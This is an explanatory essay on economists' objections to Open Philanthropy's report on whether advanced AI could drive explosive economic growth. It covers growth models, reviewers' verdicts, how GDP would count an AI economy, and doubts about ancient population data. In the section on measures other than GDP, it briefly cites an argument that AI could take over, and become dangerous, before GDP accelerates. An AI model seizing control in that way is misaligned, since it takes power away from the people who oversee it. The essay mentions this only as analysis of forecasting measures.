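# Economists' Objections to Open Philanthropy's Report on AI and Explosive Economic Growth

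## The report, its reviewers and the growth theory they share

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a report on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause explosive economic growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report, asked how plausible it is that explosive growth will occur at some time before 2100. Open Philanthropy published nine reviews alongside the report, several of them by academic economists.

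An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 20 to 30 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in two or three. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson's shorter account for general readers, gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how soon such AI might come. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, and she thought it was likely to arrive this century. If economics gave firm grounds to expect 3% growth until 2100, her forecast had to be wrong. Davidson, whose degree is in physics and philosophy according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson*, looked for such grounds and did not find them. He therefore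 claims only that explosive growth is plausible, as is stagnation. He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10% in the main text and at about 30% in an appendix. The main-text figure combines a chance above 30% that capable enough AI arrives in time with a chance above one third that explosive growth then follows.

Davidson makes three arguments. The first is historical. By the estimates he uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Some prominent growth economists explain this acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. AI systems that produce ideas might start a similar loop. The second argument doesn't depend on ancient data. It uses the standard growth models, which economists built to explain the steady growth of the past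 century. When Davidson adds the assumption that machines can do human work, those models typically produce explosive growth. The third is an argument from ignorance, for readers who trust none of the models. Growth has sped up greatly before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

### Output, capital and returns to scale

The historical argument and the argument from standard models use the same theory. It begins with a production function, an equation for how much an economy makes out of what it has:

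Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital, and economists often take it to be about one third. If α is one third, A = 1, K = 8 and L = 8, output is 8. Doubling capital to 16 with the same workers raises output only to about 10.1, and doubling it again raises output to about 12.7. The first eight extra machines add about a quarter of a unit each, and the next sixteen add about a sixth. Davidson gives the example of laptops. A first billion good ones would make many workers more productive, but after ten billion hardly anyone would be left to use the next.

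If labour doubles along with capital, output doubles too, from 8 to 16. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The intuition is that a firm can make twice as much by building and staffing a copy of its factory. The copy needs no new designs, because any number of factories can use the same design at once, while a machine can be in only one factory at a time. Paul Romer put this difference at the centre of growth theory in 1990. An economy that doubles its technology along with its capital and labour therefore more than doubles its output, which economists call increasing returns. With A = 2 and K = L = 16, output is 32, four times the original 8.

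How an economy develops over time depends on which of its inputs output can enlarge. An input is accumulable if its stock rises faster when output is higher. Capital is the plainest case:

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

Each year the economy invests a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital to wear. With output of 100, capital of 300, s = 20% and δ = 5%, it invests 20, loses 15 and ends the year with capital of 305. If output were 110, it would end with 307. But if labour and technology stay fixed, growth slows. By the time capital reaches about 462, output has risen only to about 115, and all investment goes on replacing worn-out machines.

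Anton Korinek states the general rule most clearly in his review, *Comments on GWP Growth*. He sorts growth models by the returns to all their accumulable inputs taken together. If these returns are decreasing, growth dies away unless something outside the model, such as a growing population, keeps it going. Constant returns give steady exponential growth. With increasing returns, the growth rate keeps rising, which is what "super-exponential" means.

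An economy whose only input is capital, K, can illustrate all of this. Suppose output is K^a, people invest a fifth of it, and capital doesn't wear out. When a = ½, capital grows by 20% a year at K = 1, by 10% at K = 4 and by 5% at K = 16. When a = 1, it grows by 20% at any size. When a = 1½, the rates at those three sizes are 20%, 40% and 80%. Davidson's draft had concentrated on capital and labour, but he recast his argument in terms of accumulable inputs after reading Korinek's comments.

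### Research and the supply of ideas

Technology needs an equation of its own, because in most of these models it comes from research:

dA/dt = A^φ·X

X is the research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The parameter φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, old discoveries help with new ones, but if it is negative, new discoveries get harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

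If φ = 0, A = 100 and X = 2, technology rises by 2 units in a year, or 2%. Once A reaches 200, the same researchers still add 2 units a year, but that is only 1% growth. The economy would need twice as many researchers to restore 2% growth, or four times as many if φ were −1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at that rate divided by (1 − φ). With φ = −1, if the research force grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2%.

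The economist Charles Jones introduced models of this type, called semi-endogenous, in 1995. (He is not the Ben Jones who reviewed the report.) Davidson considers them the best explanation of the past century, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person in the leading economies rose steadily, by about 2% a year. Based on these models, he also expects growth to slow unless AI prevents it. The United Nations projects much slower population growth over this century, and with fewer new people there will be fewer new researchers.

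### How the loop broke, and how AI might restore it

In the distant past, on this account, labour was accumulable as well. When most people lived near subsistence, more output meant more food, and more food meant more people. Davidson supposes that every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small population of early farmers might take 3,000 years to think of the first hundred. Their more numerous descendants might need 1,000 years for the next hundred, and a later, larger population only 300. Growth sped up because more output led to more capital, labour and technology, and the returns to the three together were increasing.

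From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Charles Jones (2001) explains it with a model in which high wages lead people to spend their time working instead of raising children. In Oded Galor and David Weil's (2000) model, faster technological progress makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. In both models, extra output eventually raises incomes instead of increasing the population. The returns to capital and technology alone were too weak, at realistic values of φ, to keep growth accelerating.

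The world's population kept growing quickly after 1880. This is consistent with the account, which depends on whether extra output makes the population grow faster. If the population grows at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to output, the ideas equation implies steady technological progress, and frontier economies have grown steadily since about 1900. Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a single structural change around the industrial revolution, and Korinek also prefers that kind of explanation.

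To show how AI could close the loop again, Davidson imagines that Google announces robots able to do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. Total labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots, and a firm can invest in robots as it invests in any machine:

dR/dt = s·Y − δ·R

R is the stock of robots. Investment can now add to labour as it does to capital. In the economy with 8 units of capital and 8 of labour, investment can double both, which doubles output, and any improvement in technology raises output further. More ideas once led to more output, then to more people, and then to more ideas again. AI systems take the place of people in this loop.

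The robots also do research, so X in the ideas equation is no longer tied to the birth rate. Dietrich Vollrath, a reviewer who thinks explosive output growth is very unlikely, considers this the best argument for it. He reasons that if the stock of AI doing research grows by 20% a year, where the number of human researchers could grow by 2%, productivity growth should rise by a factor of about ten. The factor does not depend on φ. Productivity growth rises from 2% to 20% if φ = 0, and from 1% to 10% if ideas are harder to find and φ = −1.

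All this requires AI capable enough to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. According to Davidson, if AI could take over only the production of goods and services, or only the discovery of ideas, the models give explosive growth for some realistic parameter values but not for others.

### When capital can stand in for labour

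The robots in the thought experiment replace workers perfectly. Many growth models do not require perfect replacement, and their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. At σ = 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, meaning each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

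The difference is very large once capital is abundant. The table shows the output of an economy with one unit of labour and equal weights on capital and labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output at K = 1 | Output at K = 100 | Output at K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = ½ | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| σ = 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| σ = 2 | 1 | 30 | 2,550 |

With σ = ½, adding machines can at most double output, because the single worker limits production. With σ = 1, as in the production function above, output rises without limit, but each machine adds less than the last. With σ = 2, the amount each extra machine adds stops falling at about a quarter of a unit, so output becomes nearly proportional to capital, and investment alone can sustain exponential growth. This is why the crucial condition in many of the models Davidson examined is that σ between capital and labour rises above 1. Enough capital,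 perhaps a very large amount, can then replace any given worker.

Technological progress makes growth accelerate. If each unit of capital yields a quarter of a unit of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, and nothing wears out, capital grows by 5% a year. If technology also improves by 2% a year, the yield doubles in about 35 years, and capital then grows by 10% a year. Output growth reaches 30% after nearly ninety years, or sooner if the machines also speed up research. Davidson found that in the growth models he studied, even the robot scenario could take a few decades to bring growth to 30%, though he expected the change within years.

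Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) continues this research by modelling an economy in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that is essential to unhindered growth and may leave some inessential ones to people. Output then rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and grows because computing power expands. As in the earlier models, there are constant returns to an accumulable input, but here that input is computing power instead of capital.

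Elasticities of substitution also apply to pairs of tasks and pairs of consumer goods. In these cases, a value below 1 works against explosive growth because the tasks or goods that improve slowly come to limit overall growth. Several of the reviewers' objections depend on the value being below 1.

### The nine reviewers and their verdicts

Before the reviews, the best evidence of economists' views was a survey about growth up to 2100. On average, respondents expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson did not treat this as decisive, because the organisers had shown respondents growth rates for 1900–2000 only, had not mentioned AI, and had not asked about outcomes less than 10% likely. Respondents also rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. The reviewers, by contrast, were assessing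 the argument for explosive growth directly.

Five of the nine were academic economists at the time: Ben Jones at Northwestern University, Dietrich Vollrath at the University of Houston, Paul Gaggl at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia and Jakub Growiec at the Warsaw School of Economics. Philip Trammell was a doctoral student in economics at Oxford. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ege Erdil and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher.

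Open Philanthropy lists Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl, Aschenbrenner and Erdil as reviewers of the final version of the report. Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel commented on earlier drafts, and Open Philanthropy warns that the report changed significantly after some of the reviews. The changes are clearest in Korinek's review, because Davidson added notes to it saying what he had changed in response. For example, he acknowledged that all existing growth models may leave out something important.

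Some of the reviewers had already influenced the report through their own research. Growiec had proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models gives constant exponential growth only if a parameter takes one exact value. Davidson drew on Trammell and Korinek's draft survey of models of AI and growth. Garfinkel had studied at greater length than Davidson whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution, and had reached a different conclusion.

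Ben Jones gives the fullest statement of doubt in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He praises the report's treatment of feedback loops and declines to put a number on his own view, but argues at length that the number should be low. The table lists his verdict alongside those of Vollrath, Gaggl and Korinek. The review in Gaggl's row is unsigned but is probably his.

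| Reviewer | Version read | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Final | Growth of 30% is "very unlikely"; a limited period of it, such as a decade, is more plausible than a sustained one |
| Vollrath | Final | If AI can replace humans in all tasks: about 0% for explosive growth of output, about 20% for explosive growth of productivity |
| Gaggl (probably) | Final | There is some probability of explosive growth driven by AI; a few decades of it are conceivable, and anything longer is more doubtful |
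| Korinek | Earlier draft | Super-exponential growth deserves to be taken seriously over periods that matter to humans, though not for ever; measured GWP may stagnate even so |

These verdicts can't all be compared on one scale. Vollrath's is the starkest. Davidson thought full automation would lead to explosive growth with a probability above one third, while Vollrath puts that probability at roughly zero. Yet he gives explosive growth in productivity a one-in-five chance. The two estimates differ because he expects people who become that much richer to work less. Korinek can imagine a machine economy that nearly doubles every year while the statistics for the human economy barely change. Jones's answer depends largely on how long the growth lasts, and he also doubts that AI will come to do everything.

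None of the four reviewers rejects the mathematics. One reviewer, probably Gaggl, calls semi-endogenous models the most plausible account of past growth and finds it straightforward to get explosive growth from them by adding AI. The reviewers disagree with Davidson, and with one another, about how far an actual economy would meet the conditions the equations require, and whether growth in the model would appear as growth in GWP.

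## What would be growing: output, productivity or an economy of machines

GWP measures output, but much of Davidson's argument is about research, which raises productivity (the output an economy gets from each unit of labour and capital). Output and productivity have usually risen together, but Vollrath argues that they would diverge if productivity grew very fast. Korinek doubts that GWP would capture much of the growth of a machine economy.

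### Richer people who work less

Vollrath starts with wages. If productivity grows by 30% a year and a third of the gain reaches workers, real pay rises by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. Someone who starts work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much at 35, even before any promotions, and would also have earned high returns on their savings. Vollrath sees no reason this person could not retire. Others might work the 15-hour week that John Maynard Keynes imagined, or alternate a year of work with a year of travel.

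The savings arithmetic supports him. If the worker keeps spending only the starting salary and invests the rest at 10% a year, by age 35 the fund yields about twice that salary every year. But by then people who are still working earn four times the starting salary, and their pay is still rising. Higher pay makes free time easier to afford, but it also means giving up more income for each hour off. Vollrath's argument requires the first effect to be much larger than the second.

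Output is productivity multiplied by inputs. If productivity grows 30% a year, output stays level only if inputs fall 23% a year. If capital shrinks in step with hours, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 15 offsets less than four years of that growth. To keep output level, the working week would have to be under three hours after ten years and about 13 minutes after twenty.

Hours have fallen as countries grew richer, but far more slowly than this. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell, in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), found that hours fall by a little under half a percent a year across countries and over the long run. The United States is an exception, with no trend since the Second World War. Since incomes at the frontier grew by about 2% a year, hours fell by roughly a fifth of a percent for each 1% rise in income. If pay rose by 10% a year and people responded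 in the same proportion, hours would fall by 2% a year, and productivity growth of 30% would still raise output by about 27%. If the whole productivity gain reached wages, output would grow by about 22%. Neither figure meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth, but both are well above Vollrath's suggestion that GWP might not rise at all.

These extrapolations go far beyond the range of the data. The closest test is China, where output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, as Davidson notes, without a mass withdrawal from work. But Chinese workers started out poor, and Vollrath is describing people who are already comfortable.

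His argument also applies to capital, because people who feel rich may save less. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth*, describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which a fall in saving shrinks the economy. Young people save out of their wages, and those savings fund the capital stock. As software becomes longer-lasting, firms need fewer programmers, so wages and saving fall. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital. People in this model save less because they have become poorer, whereas Vollrath suggests they may save less because they feel richer. With a much higher saving rate, the same simulation leaves people permanently better off. Imas thinks lasting negative growth is unlikely, partly because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives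 governments time to respond.

### When machines do the work

Davidson put a different case to Vollrath in correspondence. If AI took over most of the production of goods as well as research, people could work less without reducing the labour that goes into production. Vollrath first took this to mean an economy that needs hardly any inputs, so that output depends on technology alone, or Y = A. He thought that implausible for the next 50 to 100 years, because he expects production to shed labour much faster than capital. Davidson explained that he had meant robots replacing workers:

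Y = A·K

K is the stock of machines, including robots, and A is what each machine produces in a year. Vollrath agreed that this will probably be right eventually, but gave no date.

Human hours do not appear in the equation, so leisure no longer lowers output. Vollrath's estimate of about 0% for explosive output growth assumed AI that can do every human task, which is when people's working hours matter least. The estimate must therefore depend on his other arguments, about how much capital and how many goods people would want.

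When Y = A·K, growth still depends on saving. If people invest a share s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate s·A. With A at 1.5, investing a fifth of output gives growth of 30% a year, and investing a tenth gives 15%. Vollrath suggested that people might choose to invest less, since one family can use only so many robot servants. But people make this choice separately, so a few determined investors would be enough to produce fast growth, if nobody taxed or stopped them. Suppose the owners of 99% of the capital add nothing to it, while the owners of the other 1% reinvest a fifth of what their machines produce. After twenty years the second group owns about two-thirds of all capital, and the whole economy is growing by about 20% a year.

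Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, has since taken up the same equation. He argues that as technology improves, growth rises towards a ceiling set by how fast robots can reproduce. He notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and treats this as a lower bound on the ceiling. He calls the argument powerful, but it assumes that everyone has the same tastes and divides a budget in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Without that assumption, he argues, real output is no longer a reliable guide to how far technology or prosperity has advanced.

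### Two islands

Korinek's objection begins with the definition of GWP. Statisticians add up final goods, which are the things people consume and the capital goods that firms buy to use for several years. They leave out intermediate goods, which other producers use up, because the price of the final product already includes them. If a power company sells $20 of electricity to an AI company, which sells $100 of services to an insurer, which sells $500 of policies to households, GDP rises by $500, of which the three companies added $20, $80 and $400.

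Korinek asks the reader to imagine being an AI system that runs in the cloud. The server farm is a capital good and counts towards GDP when someone builds it. Most of what the system absorbs, such as energy and maintenance, is an intermediate input. If its demand for energy raises the price people pay, real human GDP may even fall. This reflects a wider view that Korinek had developed earlier. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes how he treats humans and AI systems as two kinds of agent, each of which absorbs scarce resources and contributes to the economy.

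Korinek illustrates the scenario with two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one, where technology is nearly stagnant, and sell simple goods such as oil. AIs live on the other, where technology doubles every year, and sell the humans marvellous services. Human GDP grows only modestly, because these services are a small part of what humans buy and humans pay more for energy each year. The AIs' own measure of their economy, however, would almost double annually. Korinek thinks this could go on indefinitely, and in his review he called an AI take-off with relatively stagnant human GDP one of his central scenarios.

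The example depends heavily on AI services being a small share of spending. Statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by their shares of spending. If AI services make up 2% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, they add about two percentage points to growth. At 30% of spending, they would add about thirty. For human GDP to stay nearly flat, the price of AI services has to keep falling about as fast as their quantity rises, so that their share doesn't grow.

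The real world also differs from the islands in who owns what. Davidson explains that GWP equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because money spent on goods and services ends up as someone's income. Machines have no incomes of their own under present law. An AI company's profits go to its owners and count toward GWP.

### When a data centre counts as investment

How much of a machine economy would not be counted in GWP depends on what the machines use. The table shows how the ordinary accounting rules apply to spending on AI.

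| Spending | Treatment | When it raises GWP |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre and its chips | Investment | In the year when firms build them |
| Training a new AI model | Investment in intellectual property, like other research | In the year of the training |
| Electricity and maintenance for the data centre | Intermediate | Only through the price of what the data centre helps to produce |
| AI services that a firm buys for its daily business | Intermediate | Only through the price of that firm's products |
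| A household's AI subscription | Consumption | At once |
| A free chatbot | None, if nobody pays | Not directly |

When an American company installs chips from Taiwan, US investment and US imports rise by the same amount, so US GDP does not change. But gross world product (GWP) rises, because the chips are part of Taiwan's output.

An AI economy that grew by building more machines would therefore be easy to see in GWP. Suppose new data centres account for 1% of GWP, and the number built doubles every year at constant prices while everything else grows by 3%. GWP growth passes 30% in the seventh year, even if people consume nothing the data centres produce. If the number still doubles but the price of a data centre halves each year, spending on them stays near 1% of GWP and adds only about one percentage point to growth. Korinek's scenario is most plausible if the machine economy grows through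 better software and cheaper chips, and least plausible if it needs vast numbers of new factories and power stations.

### The AI island in 2026

Korinek and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada have since tried to measure the second island. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), they place all American data centres and AI laboratories on an imaginary island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. They define its "AI GDP" as its final products minus its imports. For 2025 they count $110 billion of computing for research and training, which they treat as investment, and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $12 billion for power and about $11 billion for labour leaves $251 billion, which is about the revenue of the American passenger airlines and up from $42 billion in 2023.

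The official statistics already include these dollars, because companies buy and sell this computing in the market, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out. But the change in what a dollar buys is hard to see. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the lowest price of AI output at fixed levels of performance on standard tests, and found that it fell by about 97% a year. They put the fall in the effective price at 94%, because models also gave longer answers, so the same money bought about sixteen times as much. After this adjustment, AI GDP grew by roughly 2,600% in each of 2024 and 2025, against about 145% in dollars. In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, they identify better algorithms as the largest cause of the growth in AI production, ahead of new data centres and more efficient chips.

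The 2,600% figure is uncertain because a model that scores better on a test may not be worth proportionately more to the firm that uses it, as Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge. They also had to assume that companies divide their computing about equally between research and serving customers, and that AI services sell for one and a half times the cost of the computing. If all the improvement in quality had passed directly into final goods, US growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement is yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

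The pattern so far resembles the two islands. AI output has soared and its price has collapsed, while growth in human GDP has stayed moderate. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. But Korinek no longer suggests that this separation could last indefinitely. He and McKelvey argue that earlier technologies complemented human workers, who limited how much the economy could gain from those technologies. Once AI can replace workers, buyers may compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's AI. The price could then stop falling, and growth in AI capacity would add much more directly to GDP. This would happen only if computing power stayed scarce, because otherwise competition would keep pushing the price down towards cost.

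That argument considerably narrows the disagreement with Davidson. His scenario of explosive growth starts with AI that can replace people in nearly all work, and Korinek and McKelvey expect the two economies to converge under the same condition. But they leave open the possibility that the gains never reach people and the economies stay apart.

### Measures other than GDP

Davidson first responded to Korinek in a brief footnote, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that a virtual AI economy might grow by 30% a year while the human economy did not. He attached the footnote to one of his reasons for thinking fast growth possible, which was that AI workers could run much faster than human ones. The footnote does not settle whether such a case would count as explosive growth. Under the report's definition, it would count only if GWP included the virtual economy's output.

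Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes more clearly between how fast AI capabilities improve and how fast AI changes the world, and uses GDP only for the second. He measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily take over, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The two measures can differ widely. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. He also warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, had already argued that AI could take over before GDP accelerates.

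Trammell's criticism of GDP goes further, because better data would not resolve it. He imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later vanish, real GDP ends up lower than if they had never existed, although people have the same amount of food. Trammell thinks AI could have a similar effect by inventing many new goods whose supply grows slowly. He gives even odds that real GDP growth will peak at no more than about ten times its present rate, which is roughly the 30% in Davidson's definition.

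Some researchers now count machines instead of forecasting GDP. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), ask how long a population of robots would take to double, and how short that time could become before the Earth can hold no more. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. It bases this estimate on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, including the intermediate goods that GDP does not count separately.

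## What the historical record shows about past accelerations

Davidson uses estimates in which the growth rate of gross world product has already risen tenfold twice, and he takes this as a reason not to rule out a third tenfold rise. But the ancient figures may be wrong, or growth may have jumped once, around the industrial revolution, instead of climbing for millennia. Even if growth certainly rose from 0.3% to 3%, that may be poor evidence that 30% is possible. Ben Jones raises only this last objection. He thinks growth clearly sped up a great deal, and that it hardly matters for his purposes whether it did so smoothly or in one jump.

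### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody recorded world output in 1000 CE, let alone in 5000 BCE. Researchers estimate it by multiplying population by average income. They assume that most people lived near subsistence, so estimated income barely changes and estimated output mostly follows population. For population before 1500, economists usually rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. Jones and McEvedy joked in it that they had not pulled their figures out of the sky, or at least "not often". Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known database of historical GDP, drew heavily on the atlas for the same period.

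In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) worked out where the atlas's population figures came from. For some countries, its compilers started with the earliest modern census and worked backwards. This can work well. Two historians of England started from the 1841 census and used estimates of births, deaths and migration to calculate the population of every year back to 1541. Few other countries have such records, and the atlas often seems to use round numbers instead. It shows England gaining 750,000 people in each half-century from 1600 to 1700, and Austria gaining 250,000 in each half-century from 1650 to 1800.

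Where McEvedy and his co-author knew nothing about a country, they often copied a neighbour's population figures. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and they gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. For 35% of countries, they entered the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. In other cases they judged how many people an economy of a certain kind could feed and used that number as the population. An economist who uses such a figure to measure how the economy was doing is relying on their original judgement about that economy.

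They also preferred figures that lay on a smooth curve. They defended their world total for the year 1 because it fitted the exponential curve that, in their view, everyone agreed on. This is their most damaging habit for the dispute about explosive growth, because an exponential curve has a constant growth rate, so figures chosen to fit one cannot test whether the growth rate was constant or rising.

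The resulting errors can be large. Scholars in the early twentieth century estimated that between 1.2 and 18 million people lived in North America north of Mexico before Europeans arrived, and later work has narrowed the range only to between 1.2 and 6.1 million. Maddison doubled the atlas's figure for Peru in the year 1000. Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The atlas has Portugal growing from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39%, but Guinnane calculates that the rounding rules alone allow anything from 19% to 58%, or 0.17% to 0.46% a year.

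Adding countries together does not remove these errors. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but when Afghanistan's figure is defined as half of Iran's, any mistake about Iran enters the world total one and a half times. Different authors' world totals agree fairly well, but the atlas's compilers admit that they largely arranged that agreement themselves.

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper made the feedback between population and ideas a standard explanation of long-run growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the estimates it uses for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

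### What survives the errors

Some conclusions hold even if the figures are wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the world population was 425 million in 1500 and anywhere between 1 million and 20 million in 10,000 BCE, it grew by an average of 0.03% to 0.05% a year over the intervening 11,500 years. The twentyfold uncertainty about the starting point makes little difference to the annual rate because it is spread over so many centuries. Average growth before 1500 was therefore far below 0.3%, and between a sixtieth and a hundredth of the modern 3%.

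The timing of growth within those 11,500 years is much less certain. Commonly used population estimates are close to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. With these figures, growth averages about 0.04% a year before the year 1 and 0.06% after it, so it seems to speed up. But if the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth averages about 0.04% before and 0.03% after, and the acceleration disappears. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's essay, granted in the discussion below it that the real error could easily be larger than this. Davidson similarly concedes in the Open Philanthropy report that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

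Jones uses no ancient data to conclude that ancient growth was slow. He relies on an argument the economist Lant Pritchett published in 1997. Below a certain income, people do not have enough to eat and a population cannot sustain itself, so no society can have spent long below this floor. Jones puts American income per person today at about 100 times the floor, and Davidson says it has grown 1.8% a year since 1870.

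If income per person had always grown at 1.8% a year, in 1921 it would have been about 17 times the minimum needed to stay alive, in 1821 nearly three times, and in the 1760s equal to it. In 1721 people would have had less than half of that minimum, and in 1621 less than a tenth, which is impossible. So growth of 1.8% cannot have begun much before the late eighteenth century, and for most of human history growth in income per person must have been close to zero.

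The same calculation works for total output. Davidson puts average world income at about $10,000, which makes GWP roughly $78 trillion. If GWP had grown by 3% a year for the past thousand years, the whole world's annual output in the early eleventh century would have been about $11.

Pritchett's argument relies only on the modern figures, which are good, to show that growth rose, but it does not show how growth rose. Income would have stayed above the floor whether it grew at 0.02% a year for several thousand years and then at 0.1%, or did not change until 1750. The floor also does not limit how fast the population grew, and population growth accounts for most of the growth in GWP before modern times.

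### Roodman's forecast

The economic researcher Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, examined the growth of human society over many millennia for Open Philanthropy. The accompanying model turns the historical series into a forecast. Without its random shocks, it makes the growth rate g depend on the size of the economy, Y:

g = s·Y^B

The economy grows exponentially if B is zero, because its growth rate is the same at every size. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from a series that starts in 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by nearly half, for instance from 2% to 2.9%.

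The equation also gives the time that growth takes to rise from one rate to another:

time = (1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / B

For a rise from 3% to 30%, this is (33.3 − 3.3) / 0.55, or about 55 years. Roodman's forecast is much earlier, with a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth and an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. This is mainly because he models the slow growth of recent decades as a passing fluctuation, after which growth returns to its long-run trend. On that trend, growth would already have been about 7% in 2020, and by the equation above it would take only 20 years to rise from 7% to 30%.

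Davidson considered this too aggressive and built a variant that starts from the world's actual growth rate. Each time GWP grows by a fixed factor, such as 60%, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from those observed in the past. The median date moves to 2082, and the 80% range widens to 2035–2870. When he also gave recent data more weight, the median moved to 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes. He thinks this version is too conservative, because it includes no return to the trend at all. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that other plausible models would not have predicted any acceleration since 1880, when extra output stopped leading to extra people.

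The ancient data are poor, but their uncertainty has little effect on the forecast. Roodman fitted his model to several data sets, then moved every data point to the top of its uncertainty range, and then to the bottom. The median date never moved by as much as five years. Davidson ran a harsher test by leaving out early data altogether, fitting the model to series starting in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. In every case the model predicted explosive growth eventually, though later for the shorter series. It put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% for series starting in 1300 or earlier, but not for those starting in 1600 or later. The forecast therefore depends on including some medieval data, though the exact medieval figures matter little.

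A simple example shows why the date is so stable. Suppose growth was 0.03% a year when output was 1, and 3% when output was 4,000. A curve of Roodman's form that passes through both points has a B of about 0.56, and growth takes 54 years to rise from 3% to 30%. If the ancient growth rate was really 0.01%, a third of that estimate, B becomes 0.69 and the rise takes 44 years, only a decade less.

But the result would be the same whatever happened between those two points. Growth could have climbed steadily for ten thousand years, or it could have stayed at 0.03% until 1750 and then jumped. As long as growth was low when the economy was small and high when it was large, the fitted curve will bend upwards and lead to explosive growth. The tests show that the forecast does not depend on the doubtful figures, but they are not evidence that the equation is right, because it would produce much the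 same forecast even if it fit the history badly. Davidson accepts this, writing that uncertainty in the data hardly changes the predictions of such models but does weaken the empirical support for them.

### A gradual rise or a single step

Kremer found evidence for a gradual rise without relying on a long series of population figures. About 10,000 years ago, five parts of the world lost contact with one another: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island between Australia and Tasmania. Hunter-gatherers lived in all five. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest where the most people lived. Kremer ranked the regions by initial population and by their technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched exactly.

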